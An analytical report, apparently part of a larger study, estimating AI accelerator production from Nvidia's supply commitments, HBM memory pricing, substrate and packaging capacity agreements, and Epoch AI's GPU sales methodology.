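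Buyers sometimes also pay in advance, and the amounts usually become public through leaks. Shilov, in *Nvidia reportedly races to secure memory supply for next-gen H200 AI GPUs*, relayed a 2023 story in the Korean publication Chosun Biz, whose industry sources said Nvidia had paid Micron and SK hynix between 700 billion and 1 trillion won each, or $1.08 billion to $1.54 billion in total. The headline used the top of the range. The sources were not certain what the money was for, though people in the industry assumed it would secure HBM for the following year's accelerators.

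### Nvidia's commitments through fiscal 2027

Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $119 billion at the end of April 2026, $279 billion on 26 July and $390 billion on 25 October. Nvidia (2026) published a schedule for the July total in its 10-Q quarterly report. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) gives the October schedule. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026), citing the finance chief's written commentary, gives the same October total and the same figure for fiscal 2028.

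| When the commitments fall due | At 26 July 2026 | At 25 October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion | −$23 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion | +$116 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion | +$4 billion |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion | +$14 billion |
| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion | +$111 billion |

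Nvidia's fiscal 2027 ends in January 2027, so fiscal 2028 is roughly calendar 2027. The amount due in fiscal 2028 more than doubled between July and October, while the amount due in all later years together rose only from $100 billion to $118 billion. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that Nvidia attributed the rise mainly to memory supply over several years, so its concentration in one year is a little surprising. The new contracts may be heaviest in their first year, but the schedule would also fit Nvidia moving some deliveries forward or raising its estimate of what memory will cost in 2027.

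The $203 billion is close to what Nvidia would need to meet its sales forecast. Its revenue was $177.8 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027 and $115.8 billion in the third quarter, and it expects about $130 billion in the fourth, or about $424 billion for the year. In November, it forecast growth of 75% in fiscal 2028, which would bring revenue to about $741 billion. At the gross margin it expects, 72–73%, its cost of sales would be between $200 billion and $208 billion. The comparison is rough because cost of sales includes expenses such as warranties, and some of what Nvidia buys in fiscal 2028 will go into products it sells later. But it suggests that Nvidia has already contracted for most of the supplies it needs to meet the forecast.

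The near-term figure is harder to explain this way. Nvidia has $69 billion due in the fourth quarter of fiscal 2027, but its forecasts imply a cost of sales of only about $37 billion for that quarter. Some of the difference is probably HBM and other parts for later quarters' products, because memory has to arrive months before the finished accelerator ships. Some may be payments for capacity rather than goods. Nvidia could also reschedule part of the $69 billion.

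Commitments can therefore grow much faster than expected output. Between August and November, Nvidia's supply commitments rose 40%, but the company raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 only from about 70% to 75%. Much of the increase probably covers supplies Nvidia already expected to buy but had not yet contracted for.

Nvidia may also have motives other than expected sales. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that Nvidia's purchasing denies its rivals access to production capacity. The article also relays a Wall Street Journal report that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told senior colleagues in August that he was worried about how many wafers and how much memory the company had agreed to buy. Large cloud companies were trying to rely less on Nvidia's products. He was more confident in public that month,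 telling analysts on Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had secured a lot of supply but needed much more. The private remark is second-hand, and the two statements are compatible because a company can be short of supply this year and overcommitted in two years.

#### Why the press reports different totals

News reports have put Nvidia's total commitments at $366 billion, about $500 billion, $518 billion, $530 billion and $540 billion. The totals differ because they are for two different dates and include different kinds of obligation. Apart from supply commitments, the largest obligations are payments for cloud services and data-centre leases, and guarantees of other companies' rent and power bills.

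| Obligation | July report | October report |
|---|---|---|
| Supply and capacity | $279 billion | $390 billion |
| Cloud services and data-centre leases | $74 billion | $102 billion |
| Equity investments and capital spending | $33 billion | $26 billion (inferred) |
| Agreements with AI cloud companies | $36 billion | $32 billion |
| Maximum exposure under guarantees | $108.5 billion | $118 billion |
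| Sum | $530.5 billion | $668 billion |

The $366 billion is the total of the main table in Nvidia's July report. The table leaves out the guarantees, the agreements with AI cloud companies, and $20 billion of leases that Nvidia expects to pass to others. Including all three brings the total to $530.5 billion. Guarantees make up less than a quarter of that, but Tom's Hardware, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the whole amount as guarantees. Tom's Hardware also dates the total to the end of the July quarter, although Nvidia signed the largest guarantee, for up to $105 billion, in August.

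The two October totals cover different items. Hardwareluxx gives $518 billion for future commitments. Subtracting supply, cloud services and leases leaves $26 billion, probably equity investments and capital spending. Tom's Hardware gives $540 billion, which is exactly the sum of supply, the agreements with AI cloud companies and the guarantees, so it appears to omit the $102 billion of cloud services and leases. A total on the same basis as the $530 billion for July would be about $668 billion. None of these totals is useful for estimating chip production, because only the supply commitments pay for making accelerators.

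### Is $160 billion of it memory?

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026) popularised a figure for Nvidia's memory contracts. The article's text qualifies the headline, putting the memory that Nvidia agreed to buy during the quarter at "up to" $160 billion. Nvidia's total supply commitments rose by exactly that amount, from $119 billion to $279 billion.

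Nvidia attributed the increase mainly, but not entirely, to memory. In prepared remarks quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Memory Stocks Surge Overnight After Nvidia More Than Doubles Purchases*, chief financial officer Colette Kress described the rise as "primarily related to the procurement of memory". In the 10-Q, Nvidia described its supply commitments more broadly as "primarily memory and manufacturing facilities". Its note on commitments has a single line for supply and capacity and does not divide it between memory, wafers, packaging and substrates. The accounts of the October figures also name memory as the main cause of the rise without giving an amount.

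If "primarily" means more than half, memory accounted for more than $80 billion of the $160 billion increase. Nvidia's outstanding memory contracts could still total more than $160 billion, because the $119 billion it had already committed in April also included memory. If half of the April total and three-quarters of the increase were memory, Nvidia would have had about $180 billion of memory contracts in July. If those shares were a quarter and 55%, it would have had about $118 billion.

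The $160 billion increase in Nvidia's commitments is the value of new contracts signed in the quarter minus deliveries from suppliers. Nvidia's cost of sales was about $24 billion in the quarter. If most of that came from deliveries under existing contracts, Nvidia must have signed well over $160 billion of new ones.

The figure became less accurate as it spread. The title of the Russian article *Только за прошлый квартал Nvidia должна была закупить память на 160 млрд* (2026) means that Nvidia was due to buy $160 billion of memory in the last quarter alone. The article compares this amount with Nvidia's quarterly revenue of less than $100 billion, but says it is unclear whether the purchases took place. Under Nvidia's schedule, only $92 billion of the $279 billion total was due by the end of January 2027.

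The same reasoning gives a minimum for October. Nvidia also attributed most of that quarter's $111 billion rise to memory, so memory accounted for more than $55 billion. Adding the $80 billion from the previous quarter gives at least $135 billion of outstanding memory contracts, or 35% of the $390 billion. The true figure is probably much higher, because this minimum treats "primarily" as just over half and assumes that Nvidia had no memory on order in April. The public record gives no firm upper limit below the full $390 billion.

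### What a commitment obliges Nvidia to do

A dollar of commitments can stand for promises of very different strength.

| Form | What the buyer owes | If the buyer changes its mind |
|---|---|---|
| Firm order | The price of a stated quantity of goods | It must normally pay, or compensate the seller for its loss |
| Cancellable order | Little or nothing until a cut-off date | It can cancel or postpone, sometimes for a fee or the cost of materials |
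| Capacity reservation | A fee, or a minimum amount of purchases | It may lose the fee or have to pay for the shortfall |
| Prepayment | Cash in advance, usually credited against later deliveries | It may lose some of the money, depending on the contract |

One contract can combine several of these. For example, a designer might reserve three years of HBM production, pay 10% of the value in advance and place firm orders two quarters ahead. The supplier would already hold the prepayment, and would have a strong claim to payment for the next two quarters' memory and a weaker claim to payment for the rest. An announcement of only the deal's total value would not show how much falls into each category.

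Nvidia says in its 10-Q that its agreements let suppliers buy inventory according to criteria Nvidia sets. "In certain instances", Nvidia can cancel, reschedule or adjust these agreements before it places firm orders, though doing so may cost it money. It could therefore drop some of the $279 billion in commitments at limited cost, but it does not disclose how much, so an outsider cannot tell whether the share is 5% or 50%.

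Prepayments also complicate the total. When Nvidia pays in advance, the payment becomes an asset on its balance sheet, and the amount it still has to pay falls. Adding prepayments to commitments could count the same memory twice if the commitments already include its full price. Memory that has arrived moves to inventory, which stood at $32 billion in July. Nvidia also uses prepayments outside memory, including in its packaging agreements with Amkor. Tom's Hardware reports that Kress raised the possibility of more such help for suppliers in November.

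Refusing a delivery also costs a buyer less in a shortage than in a slump. If Nvidia had refused a delivery of HBM in the summer of 2026, the supplier could probably have sold most of it to another designer and lost little. In a slump, the supplier might find no other buyer and could claim much larger damages. A shortage protects the buyer less when the memory is made to one customer's design. In August, Nvidia announced its own type of HBM, NVHBM, which it will supply only to its partners, so a memory maker could not easily resell it to AMD or Google.

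Nvidia has already lost money on commitments it could not use. In April 2025, the US government began requiring a licence for exports to China of the H20, an accelerator Nvidia had designed for that market. Nvidia then took a $4.5 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase obligations. At the time, its commitments were a small fraction of what they are now, but it had ordered parts for a particular product and could not avoid the cost under its contracts when demand disappeared.

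A supplier might also renegotiate with its largest customer rather than sue. In practice, the strength of a commitment depends partly on how much each side expects to need the other in later years.

### What memory costs

HBM contract prices are private, but Nvidia has acknowledged that they rose sharply in 2026. On the August call, Kress described "extreme pricing conditions in memory" and said the increases had exceeded Nvidia's expectations and would continue into 2027. She lowered the company's forecast for gross margin, the share of revenue left after product costs. Gross margin was 75% in the July quarter, and Nvidia expected it to fall to 71–72% by the quarter ending in January 2027.

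Outsiders cannot work out the memory price from that drop, because Nvidia does not publish memory's share of its costs. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the October quarter, so its costs were about 25 cents per dollar of revenue. At a margin of 71.5%, they would be 28.5 cents, or 13% higher. If nothing else changed, memory would have to cost about 33% more to explain the difference if it made up 40% of the costs, and about 22% more if it made up 60%. Nvidia is also switching its production from Blackwell to the more complex Vera Rubin systems, which would affect the margin even if memory prices stayed the same.

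According to Tom's Hardware, SemiAnalysis estimates that SK hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00–3.30 per gigabit in 2027 for HBM4, the newest generation. Other large customers, such as AMD, Amazon, Broadcom and Google, would pay $3.70–4.10. That is $24.00–26.40 per gigabyte for Nvidia and $29.60–32.80 for the others.

On these estimates, Nvidia's rivals would pay about 23% more for the same memory. Such a discount is plausible for the largest buyer, especially one that commits several years ahead. SemiAnalysis also believes that Nvidia informally gives SK Group, the parent of SK hynix, preferential access to its GPUs. If so, the price in dollars understates what SK hynix receives for its HBM. Neither company has published a price that could confirm the estimates, which were made before the year they cover.

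### From dollars to accelerators

To convert spending on HBM into a number of accelerators, an analyst divides it by the price per gigabyte, then by the memory in each accelerator. The older H200 has 141 gigabytes. Blackwell packages have eight stacks of HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*. With 36-gigabyte stacks, the total is 288 gigabytes, the same as Rubin.

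The example below shows what $10 billion buys at three prices. The $24.00 and $32.80 prices are the lowest and highest SemiAnalysis estimates. The $12.00 price is an assumption, set at half the lowest estimate to show the effect of a doubling in price.

| Price per gigabyte | HBM bought for $10 billion | Accelerators with 141 GB | Accelerators with 288 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12.00 | 833 million GB | 5.91 million | 2.89 million |
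| $24.00 | 417 million GB | 2.96 million | 1.45 million |
| $32.80 | 305 million GB | 2.16 million | 1.06 million |

At 288 gigabytes per accelerator, the same $10 billion buys memory for 1.45 million accelerators at the low price estimate and 1.06 million at the high one. If a buyer raised its spending by 30%, from $10 billion to $13 billion, while the price rose from $24.00 to $32.80 per gigabyte, it would get enough memory for 1.38 million accelerators, 5% fewer than before.

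A design change can have a larger effect than a price change. If the price of memory doubled from $12.00 to $24.00 per gigabyte while a company switched from 141-gigabyte to 288-gigabyte accelerators, the company would have to spend about four times as much on memory to make the same number of accelerators. Each new accelerator would be more powerful, so the company's total computing capacity could still grow. Faulty packages slightly reduce all the numbers in the table.

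Applied to Nvidia's commitments, the method gives a very wide range, from about 18 million to about 42 million accelerators with 288 gigabytes of HBM each. The low figure assumes the minimum of $135 billion in memory spending and a price of $26.40 per gigabyte. The high figure assumes that three-quarters of the $390 billion is for memory and that the price is $24.00. Even this range assumes that all the memory is HBM. Nvidia also buys cheaper, low-power memory for the CPUs in its data-centre systems, and it has not said how much of its memory spending goes on that.

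The total may also rise without new orders. Suppose a contract fixes the volume at 1 billion gigabytes a year for three years but leaves the price open. At an expected price of $24 a gigabyte, the buyer would value its commitment at $72 billion. If the expected price later rose to $30, the same commitment would be valued at $90 billion. Nvidia has not disclosed whether its memory contracts work like this, so price rises could account for part of the growth in its commitments since April.

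### The size of the HBM market

Epoch AI relies on Micron's estimates of the HBM market, which are $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. Micron is well placed to estimate the total because it knows its own sales exactly and talks to the same customers as its two rivals. But it also benefits when investors expect the market to grow.

Micron's forecasts for the high-bandwidth memory market have tended to be too low. In September 2024, it expected the market to be worth more than $25 billion in 2025. It raised that forecast to $30 billion in December and to $35 billion in March 2025, an increase of 40% in six months. In December 2024, it forecast that the market would pass $100 billion in 2030, but a year later it changed the date to 2028. The new date implies growth of about 40% a year from 2025, to about $49 billion in 2026 and $69 billion in 2027.

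An estimate based on chip numbers gives a higher figure. Tom's Hardware cites a Fubon Research projection that Nvidia will supply 8.2 million data-centre GPUs in 2026. If each had 288 gigabytes of HBM at $24 per gigabyte, Nvidia alone would need about $57 billion of memory. That is probably too high for Nvidia, because some of its products have less memory and the price is an estimate for 2027, but other designers' purchases would add to the total. The 2026 market is therefore probably worth more than $50 billion. Micron made its last forecast before memory prices had risen as far as Kress described in August.

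Nvidia's commitments suggest that Micron's path is also too low for 2027. If memory makes up 35% of the $203 billion due in fiscal 2028, which is its minimum share of Nvidia's total commitments, Nvidia would spend about $71 billion on memory. If the share is half, it would spend over $100 billion. Both amounts exceed the $69 billion that Micron's path implies for all buyers combined, although Nvidia's commitments also cover memory other than HBM.

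All of these market figures are in dollars, so they reflect both price and quantity, and the doubling from 2024 to 2025 does not mean that suppliers shipped twice as many gigabytes. A buyer's share by value can also differ from its share of the memory. If Nvidia bought 60 million gigabytes at $24 and its rivals bought 40 million at $30, Nvidia would have 60% of the memory but only about 55% of the market by value. Epoch AI's finding that four designers used over 90% of HBM is also a share by value. Epoch multiplies the estimated memory in the four designers' accelerators by an estimated price per gigabyte, so if they paid less than Epoch assumed, their share by value was smaller.

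## Substrate allocations and packaging capacity reserved by Nvidia outside TSMC

Every accelerator package needs an ABF substrate, and few companies can make the large ones. On 21 October and 17 November 2026, Nvidia announced agreements to expand production at four substrate makers, two outside packagers and a testing company. It described most of the expansions as multiples of current capacity, such as "3x" or "2.5x", without giving the current capacity. Outsiders can tell how fast Nvidia wants its supply to grow, but they can't work out how many accelerators it will be able to build.

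### Why substrates are hard to count

A substrate maker starts with a core, a stiff panel of glass cloth and resin. It laminates build-up film onto both sides, drills tiny holes and plates the copper wiring, then repeats these steps for each further pair of layers before cutting the panel into individual substrates. A panel yields fewer substrates when they are larger, and adding layers requires more passes through the same machines.

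AI has increased both the area of substrates and their number of layers. *업계 1위 일본이 움직였다…반도체 전쟁의 새 승부처 ‘꿈틀’*, a Korean newspaper article by Kim from February 2026, reports that a server substrate has more than four times the area of a PC substrate and at least twice as many layers, often over 20. The example below uses those proportions, but its other figures, including the prices, are invented. It assumes panels 500 millimetres square and the same machine time for every layer.

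| | PC substrates | Server substrates |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 40 × 40 mm | 80 × 80 mm |
| Layers | 10 | 20 |
| Panels a month | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Substrates a month | 1.44 million | 180,000 |
| Panel area a month | 2,500 m² | 1,250 m² |
| Price of one substrate | $5 | $80 |
| Revenue a month | $7.2 million | $14.4 million |

If the factory switches from PC to server substrates, it makes 87.5% fewer pieces and half the area with the same machines, yet earns twice as much. Area multiplied by layers is 25,000 square metres in both cases, so it is a better measure of capacity than the other measures. It still leaves out yield, which tends to be lower for large substrates.

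Press reports do not always make the unit of substrate capacity clear. *欣興樂見階載板需求復甦強勁 楊廠新增客戶 光復廠也要擴產* (Chang, 2025) put the capacity of Unimicron's KF plant in Taiwan at 3,000 *pian* a month, rising to 4,000 by the end of 2025. Reports on Kinsus, a smaller Taiwanese substrate maker, give its capacity as 40 million *pian* a month. The word can mean a sheet or a piece, and none of these reports defines it. Unimicron's figure probably refers to panels and Kinsus's to finished substrates.

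#### Film and glass cloth

Substrate makers also depend on suppliers for Ajinomoto's build-up film and for the glass cloth in the core, often called T-glass. This cloth expands very little when heated, which helps keep a large substrate flat. In the example above, a server substrate needs about eight times as much film as a PC substrate because it has four times the area and twice the layers. Ajinomoto does not have to publish how much film it sells, and estimating the number of substrates from that figure would also require their average area and layer count.

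Unimicron said the gap between supply and demand for materials had narrowed from about 15% to less than 10% in half a year as new suppliers passed its tests, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN (*欣興明年ABF產能拚增三至四成CPO載板已出貨、客戶預付款先到位*). Substrate makers can give scarce materials to their most profitable products, so a 10% shortage need not mean 10% fewer accelerators. Unimicron also said its tightest production step was now the core, because customers were adding core layers to stop large substrates from warping.

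Shortages make revenue a worse guide to output. Analysts cited in UDN's *輝達訂單太旺 法人調高景碩獲利預估值及目標價* expect Kinsus to raise prices by 5–10% a quarter, which compounds to 22–46% a year, as glass cloth, copper foil and film become more expensive. Ibiden's *２０２６年３月期 決算概要（連結）* (2026), the Japanese company's summary of its annual results, forecasts that its electronics sales will grow 35.6%, from ¥243 billion to ¥330 billion, in the year to March 2027. Output would rise about 12% if Ibiden's average price rose 22%, but fall 7% if the price rose 46%.

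### What Nvidia announced

The table combines Nvidia's October and November announcements with the suppliers' statements. The figure for Nvidia's investment in Kinsus comes from UDN's *景碩宣布獲得輝達逾十億美元投資 擴充 AI 先進載板產能*.

| Supplier | Stated expansion | Timing | Money from Nvidia | Main figures missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibiden, Ono plant | 3 times current plant capacity | New capacity from Q1 2028 | "Multibillion-dollar" advance | Current capacity, Nvidia's share |
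| Unimicron, KF plant | No ratio | From Q2 2027, full by mid-2028 | Not stated | Size of expansion, Nvidia's share |
| Kinsus, Youth campus | More than 3.5 times the capacity now dedicated to Nvidia | Production from late 2027, added capacity by Q3 2028 | More than $1 billion | Capacity now dedicated to Nvidia |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | "Significant portion" of its capacity by 2028 | Deliveries from 2026 | Not stated | The portion, total capacity |
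| Amkor, South Korea | Interposer wafers up more than 300% | End of 2028 | $1.3 billion agreement | Current wafers, Nvidia's share |
| SPIL, optical engines | 15 times, then double again | Mid-2027, then end of 2028 | Not stated | Current output |
| KYEC, US plant | No ratio for the plant | High volume in April 2027 | $1.1 billion advance | Number of testers, packages tested |

Nvidia plans to increase substrate capacity for all its products 2.5 times over three years. In November, it added a packaging expansion at SPIL, with new lines due by mid-2029.

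Kinsus's statement gives more financial detail than Nvidia's. Nvidia is paying cash for new equipment at the Youth campus in Taoyuan, and the two companies are discussing investments in further plants to secure supply until at least 2030. Kinsus did not say how many substrates the new equipment will make. The November agreement probably came too late to be included in the $390 billion of supply commitments Nvidia reported as of 25 October.

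Nvidia's share of Unimicron's expansion is the hardest to estimate. Unimicron expects its total ABF capacity to grow 30–40% in 2027, mostly from a second factory at the KF site, and Bank of America attributes growth of more than 30% to that factory. Nvidia will gain the equivalent of about 15% of Unimicron's current capacity if it has reserved half of the factory, or about 30% if it has reserved all of it. UDN's *欣興有底氣 大摩按讚* reports that Morgan Stanley thinks the agreement probably covers the project's second phase, but Unimicron says several customers have booked the new KF factory and another at Yangmei for five years.

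The Samsung Electro-Mechanics agreement describes Nvidia's supply in two vague terms. Samsung Electro-Mechanics (2026) expects the volume it supplies to Nvidia to grow at a "double-digit annual rate" from 2026. At 10% a year, deliveries in 2028 would be 1.21 times those in 2026, and at 99% almost four times. It also promises that Nvidia will account for a "significant portion" of its capacity by 2028, which could reasonably mean 20% or 60%.

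### What the ratios imply

#### Kinsus

Kinsus's ratio is the easiest to use because it applies to capacity dedicated to Nvidia. The expansion will raise that capacity to at least 3.5 times its current level, but the current number of substrates a month is missing.

UDN's figures put Kinsus's total ABF capacity at 40 million pieces a month in 2026, 65 million in 2028 and 80 million in 2029. Nvidia cannot have more than Kinsus's entire output, so K is at most about 18.6 million pieces a month. The table shows what smaller values of K would mean for Nvidia and for Kinsus's other customers.

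| Nvidia now (K) | Nvidia in 2028 (3.5K) | Others now | Others in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 7 million | 38 million | 58 million |
| 5 million | 17.5 million | 35 million | 47.5 million |
| 10 million | 35 million | 30 million | 30 million |
| 15 million | 52.5 million | 25 million | 12.5 million |

If Nvidia took 10 million pieces a month, it would use as much capacity as Kinsus plans to add, and other customers' supply would stay the same. Those customers would get more if Nvidia took less, but if it took more, they would lose supply even though Kinsus's capacity had grown by more than half. The calculation counts all pieces equally, so it understates how much capacity Nvidia would use if its substrates are larger than average.

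To estimate how many accelerators Nvidia could build, an outsider would need to know both K and how Nvidia divides the dedicated capacity between CPUs and GPUs. Analysts expect Kinsus to make more than half of the substrates for Nvidia's Vera CPUs in 2027, and the dedicated capacity may include these.

#### Ibiden

Ibiden's ratio describes the whole Ono plant, not Nvidia's share of its output. If the plant's output triples, Nvidia's supply will quadruple if its share rises from 60% to 80%, but will grow to only 2.25 times its current level if its share falls from 80% to 60%. To calculate Nvidia's supply, an outsider needs the plant's current capacity and Nvidia's share before and after the expansion.

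"Current" is also ambiguous because Ibiden has been equipping its Ono plant in stages. In December 2024, Mochizuki and Furukawa reported in *Nvidia supplier Ibiden weighs faster expansion to meet AI demand, says CEO* that the plant would open at 25% of planned capacity in late 2025 and reach 50% by March 2026. Tripling capacity would give 75% of the original plan from the first level, 150% from the second, and 300% if Ibiden had installed all the planned equipment before Nvidia's announcement.

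Ibiden expects its total capacity to double by fiscal 2030, according to UDN's *高階載板供不應求！日廠Ibiden宣布擴產計畫 可多達四座廠 股價飆10%*, which cites Bloomberg. If Ono triples and no other plant shrinks, Ono can be at most half of Ibiden's current capacity. For example, if Ono had 50 of Ibiden's 100 units today, it would grow to 150 while the other plants stayed at 50, for a total of 200.

Ibiden's spending suggests a smaller share for Ono. Park (2026), in *日 이비덴, AI 반도체 기판에 2조엔 투자 추진…공장동 4개 신설*, reports that the company is investing ¥280 billion at Ono and ¥220 billion at its Gama plant. If the ¥280 billion pays for the whole tripling of Ono's capacity, it adds twice what the plant has now, so each addition equal to Ono's current capacity costs ¥140 billion. At that price, the combined ¥500 billion would add about 3.6 times Ono's current capacity. If this doubles the company's output, Ono now has about 28%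 of the total.

Ibiden has since announced another ¥151 billion for CPU substrates. Morningstar's *Ibiden Plans $1.07 Billion Investment to Boost GPU Packaging Materials Capacity* (2026) reports that it also announced ¥171.5 billion for GPU substrates at Ono. Including both investments lowers the estimate to 17%. Both percentages are rough, because a new building costs more than machines in an existing one, and the latest Ono investment will start production only in fiscal 2030. Both are also shares of an unknown total.

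#### All of Nvidia's substrates

Nvidia's overall ratio could be more useful than any supplier's because it covers the company's whole supply. To use it, an outsider would need to know how many Rubin substrates a month Nvidia's current capacity could produce if it made nothing else. That figure would give both the baseline and the unit. A count of all substrates would not be enough because it would mix large GPU substrates with smaller ones.

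Fubon Research's forecast that Nvidia will supply 8.2 million data-centre GPUs in 2026 can serve as a rough substitute. If Nvidia's substrate capacity is just enough for those GPUs, 2.5 times that capacity would support 20.5 million GPUs a year by late 2029, provided the designs stayed the same. If the substrates instead grew 50% in area and gained 20% more layers, each would need 1.8 times as much capacity, and the total would drop to 11.4 million.

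Tom's Hardware reports that Fubon expects Nvidia to supply 12.4 million GPUs in 2028. Another year of growth at the same rate would bring that to about 15.2 million in 2029, or 1.86 times the 2026 figure. If substrate capacity reached the 2.5-times target, Nvidia would then have 34% more of it per GPU than in 2026. The target therefore does not imply 2.5 times as many accelerators, since larger substrates or more CPUs and network switches could use the extra capacity, or Nvidia may want some to spare.

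Nvidia also gave two accounts of what the target includes. In the summary of its October announcement, it attributed the whole increase to agreements with Ibiden, Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Unimicron. In the main text, it said those agreements would contribute to the increase and that more were under way. If the main text is right, the Kinsus agreement probably counts towards the target. If the summary is right, the Kinsus agreement is additional, and the total would rise 2.75 times if Kinsus supplies 10% of Nvidia's current capacity.

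### Packaging, optics and testing

Amkor's target has the same problem as Kinsus's. An increase of more than 300% means more than four times the current capacity. If Amkor can now process 5,000 interposer wafers a month in South Korea, it would reach 20,000, and if it can process 15,000, it would reach 60,000. The additional 15,000 or 45,000 wafers would equal 12% or 35% of the 130,000 a month that analysts expect from TSMC in 2026. Nvidia did not say whether all of the new capacity is for its own products.

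Amkor put its South Korean agreement with Nvidia at $1.3 billion and its total agreements with Nvidia at $3 billion. The earlier Arizona agreement, which Amkor announced in July, was for $1.5 billion, so the two add up to $2.8 billion, which fits Nvidia's "nearly $3 billion" better than Amkor's total. The Arizona agreement covers development as well as packaging capacity, and Amkor did not say how much of the $1.5 billion Nvidia would pay in advance.

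SPIL's much larger increase, 15 times by mid-2027 and 30 times by the end of 2028, is in optical engines, which convert electrical signals to light so that chips can exchange data over optical fibre. Co-packaged optics, which puts the engines beside the chip in the same package, is a new product, so SPIL may have started from very little. Its output of optical engines does not show how many accelerators it can package.

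Nvidia expects its total testing capacity to double from 2026 to 2027, with expansions in the United States, Taiwan and Singapore. KYEC, a Taiwanese company that Tom's Hardware says tests nearly all of Nvidia's chips, filed a notice of its agreement with Nvidia on 13 October. KYEC will reserve its new US capacity for Nvidia and credit Nvidia's advance payment against future testing fees. The contract ends once the advance is used up, so its length depends on how much testing Nvidia buys.

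UDN's *京元電赴美設廠 輝達搶產能！雙方簽訂客戶預付款協議* notes that KYEC's regulatory notice left out the amount of Nvidia's prepayment and the date when the capacity would open. Nvidia announced both in its own publicity eight days later. The $1.1 billion prepayment is 79% of the $1.4 billion that KYEC's board had authorised for the US investment, so Nvidia may be financing most of the plant.

### What remains for other buyers

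AMD, Google and Amazon have not announced their substrate allocations, but Samsung Electro-Mechanics, which supplies all three, has promised Nvidia a significant portion of its 2028 capacity. In February, Kim described Ibiden as the sole supplier of substrates for Nvidia's GPUs. Before making that promise, Samsung Electro-Mechanics already supplied Google, Amazon and Broadcom, and made substrates for AMD's MI300 and MI400 accelerators. It expected its lines to be nearly full in the second half of 2026, and existing customers were asking for more.

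Other customers could still get as many substrates as before if Samsung Electro-Mechanics expands enough. If Nvidia's share of capacity rises from almost nothing to 20% in 2028, total capacity must grow 25% to leave everyone else with the same amount. If Nvidia's share rises to 40%, total capacity must grow 67%. Samsung Electro-Mechanics is building new factories but has not published their capacity.

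Nvidia's money may also pay for lines that suppliers would not otherwise have built. Unimicron required customers to pay in advance before it expanded, and says the advances it has collected in 2026 exceed the cost of its new KF and Yangmei factories. Ibiden says its customers share the cost of its ¥500 billion investment plan and also pay advances. Nvidia's share of a new factory may therefore overstate the capacity its rivals have lost.

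There is good evidence that substrates are in short supply across the industry. UDN's *景碩積極擴產 法人估今年 EPS 上看12元* cites analysts who say Kinsus is using 95% of its ABF capacity, and Unimicron says it cannot meet demand even with almost all its lines running. Morgan Stanley expects the shortage to last from 2027 to 2030 and prices to rise by at least 25% in 2027, though it also recommends Unimicron's shares. Ibiden's forecast is more persuasive, because a company gains little from telling investors that it can't keep up with its market. Ibiden expects demand to reach 3.5 times the current level by fiscal 2030, while its own capacity doubles.

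None of this shows which chip designers are short of supply. AMD announced more than $10 billion of investment in Taiwan's chip industry in May 2026, and its chief executive, Lisa Su, said in October that it would invest more. AMD is also working with substrate makers and packagers to raise production substantially in 2027, but that doesn't show whether it has secured enough supply. Google has reportedly reserved Intel capacity to package more than 3 million TPUs in 2028, which would make it less dependent on TSMC's packaging lines but not on substrate makers. Unimicron, where Nvidia has reserved capacity, plans to start mass-producing substrates for Intel's EMIB-T packages in 2027.

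## How many accelerators have been made and sold

Nvidia, Google and Amazon do not regularly publish how many accelerators they make or sell. The most complete outside count is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database that combines company accounts with reported prices and occasional statements by executives. Epoch tries to count accelerators that have reached their buyers and are ready to install, whether or not they are running.

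Epoch's estimates for three products can be checked against company statements. Its estimate is 8% higher than Nvidia's figure for Hopper GPUs and 15% lower for Blackwell. Its first estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 was almost 80% too high. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys, so the TPU estimate can't be checked in the same way.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of GPUs

Nvidia's quarterly results include a few GPU counts, but these mostly describe plans. For the quarter that ended in October 2025, Nvidia (2025) reported $51.2 billion of data-centre revenue but did not give the number of GPUs shipped. In the same press release, it mentioned 100,000 Blackwell GPUs for a US government supercomputer and more than 250,000 GPUs for South Korea, but did not say how many had been delivered.

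Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how Epoch estimates the undisclosed number of Nvidia accelerators sold. Epoch starts with Nvidia's compute revenue, which excludes most networking equipment, and subtracts the 1–5% that it assumes comes from software and rented cloud capacity. It splits the rest among chip generations, mostly using executives' comments on earnings calls, then divides each generation's revenue by a range of likely prices.

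The quarter that ended in January 2025 is a convenient example because Nvidia disclosed its Blackwell revenue, which was $11 billion. Epoch puts this at about a third of the total, implying a total of about $33 billion. Removing 3% for software and cloud services leaves $32 billion. Epoch estimates that the H20, the accelerator for the Chinese market, made up about 13% of revenue, or $4.3 billion. The remaining $16.7 billion would have come from the H100 and H200, the main Hopper GPUs. The table uses Epoch's price ranges, and the middle price is the geometric mean of each range.

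| GPU | Revenue | Price range | Units at high price | Units at middle price | Units at low price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell | $11.0 billion | $33,000–42,000 | 262,000 | 295,000 | 333,000 |
| H100 and H200 | $16.7 billion | $25,000–32,000 | 522,000 | 590,000 | 668,000 |
| H20 | $4.3 billion | $10,000–15,000 | 287,000 | 351,000 | 430,000 |
| Total | $32.0 billion | | 1.07 million | 1.24 million | 1.43 million |

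Epoch uses repeated sampling (Monte Carlo simulation), as in its CoWoS estimate, rather than adding up the extremes. Its 90% interval is narrower than the range in the table because a high price for one GPU often coincides with a low price for another. If each price range is a 90% interval and the errors are independent, the interval for this quarter is about 1.13–1.35 million.

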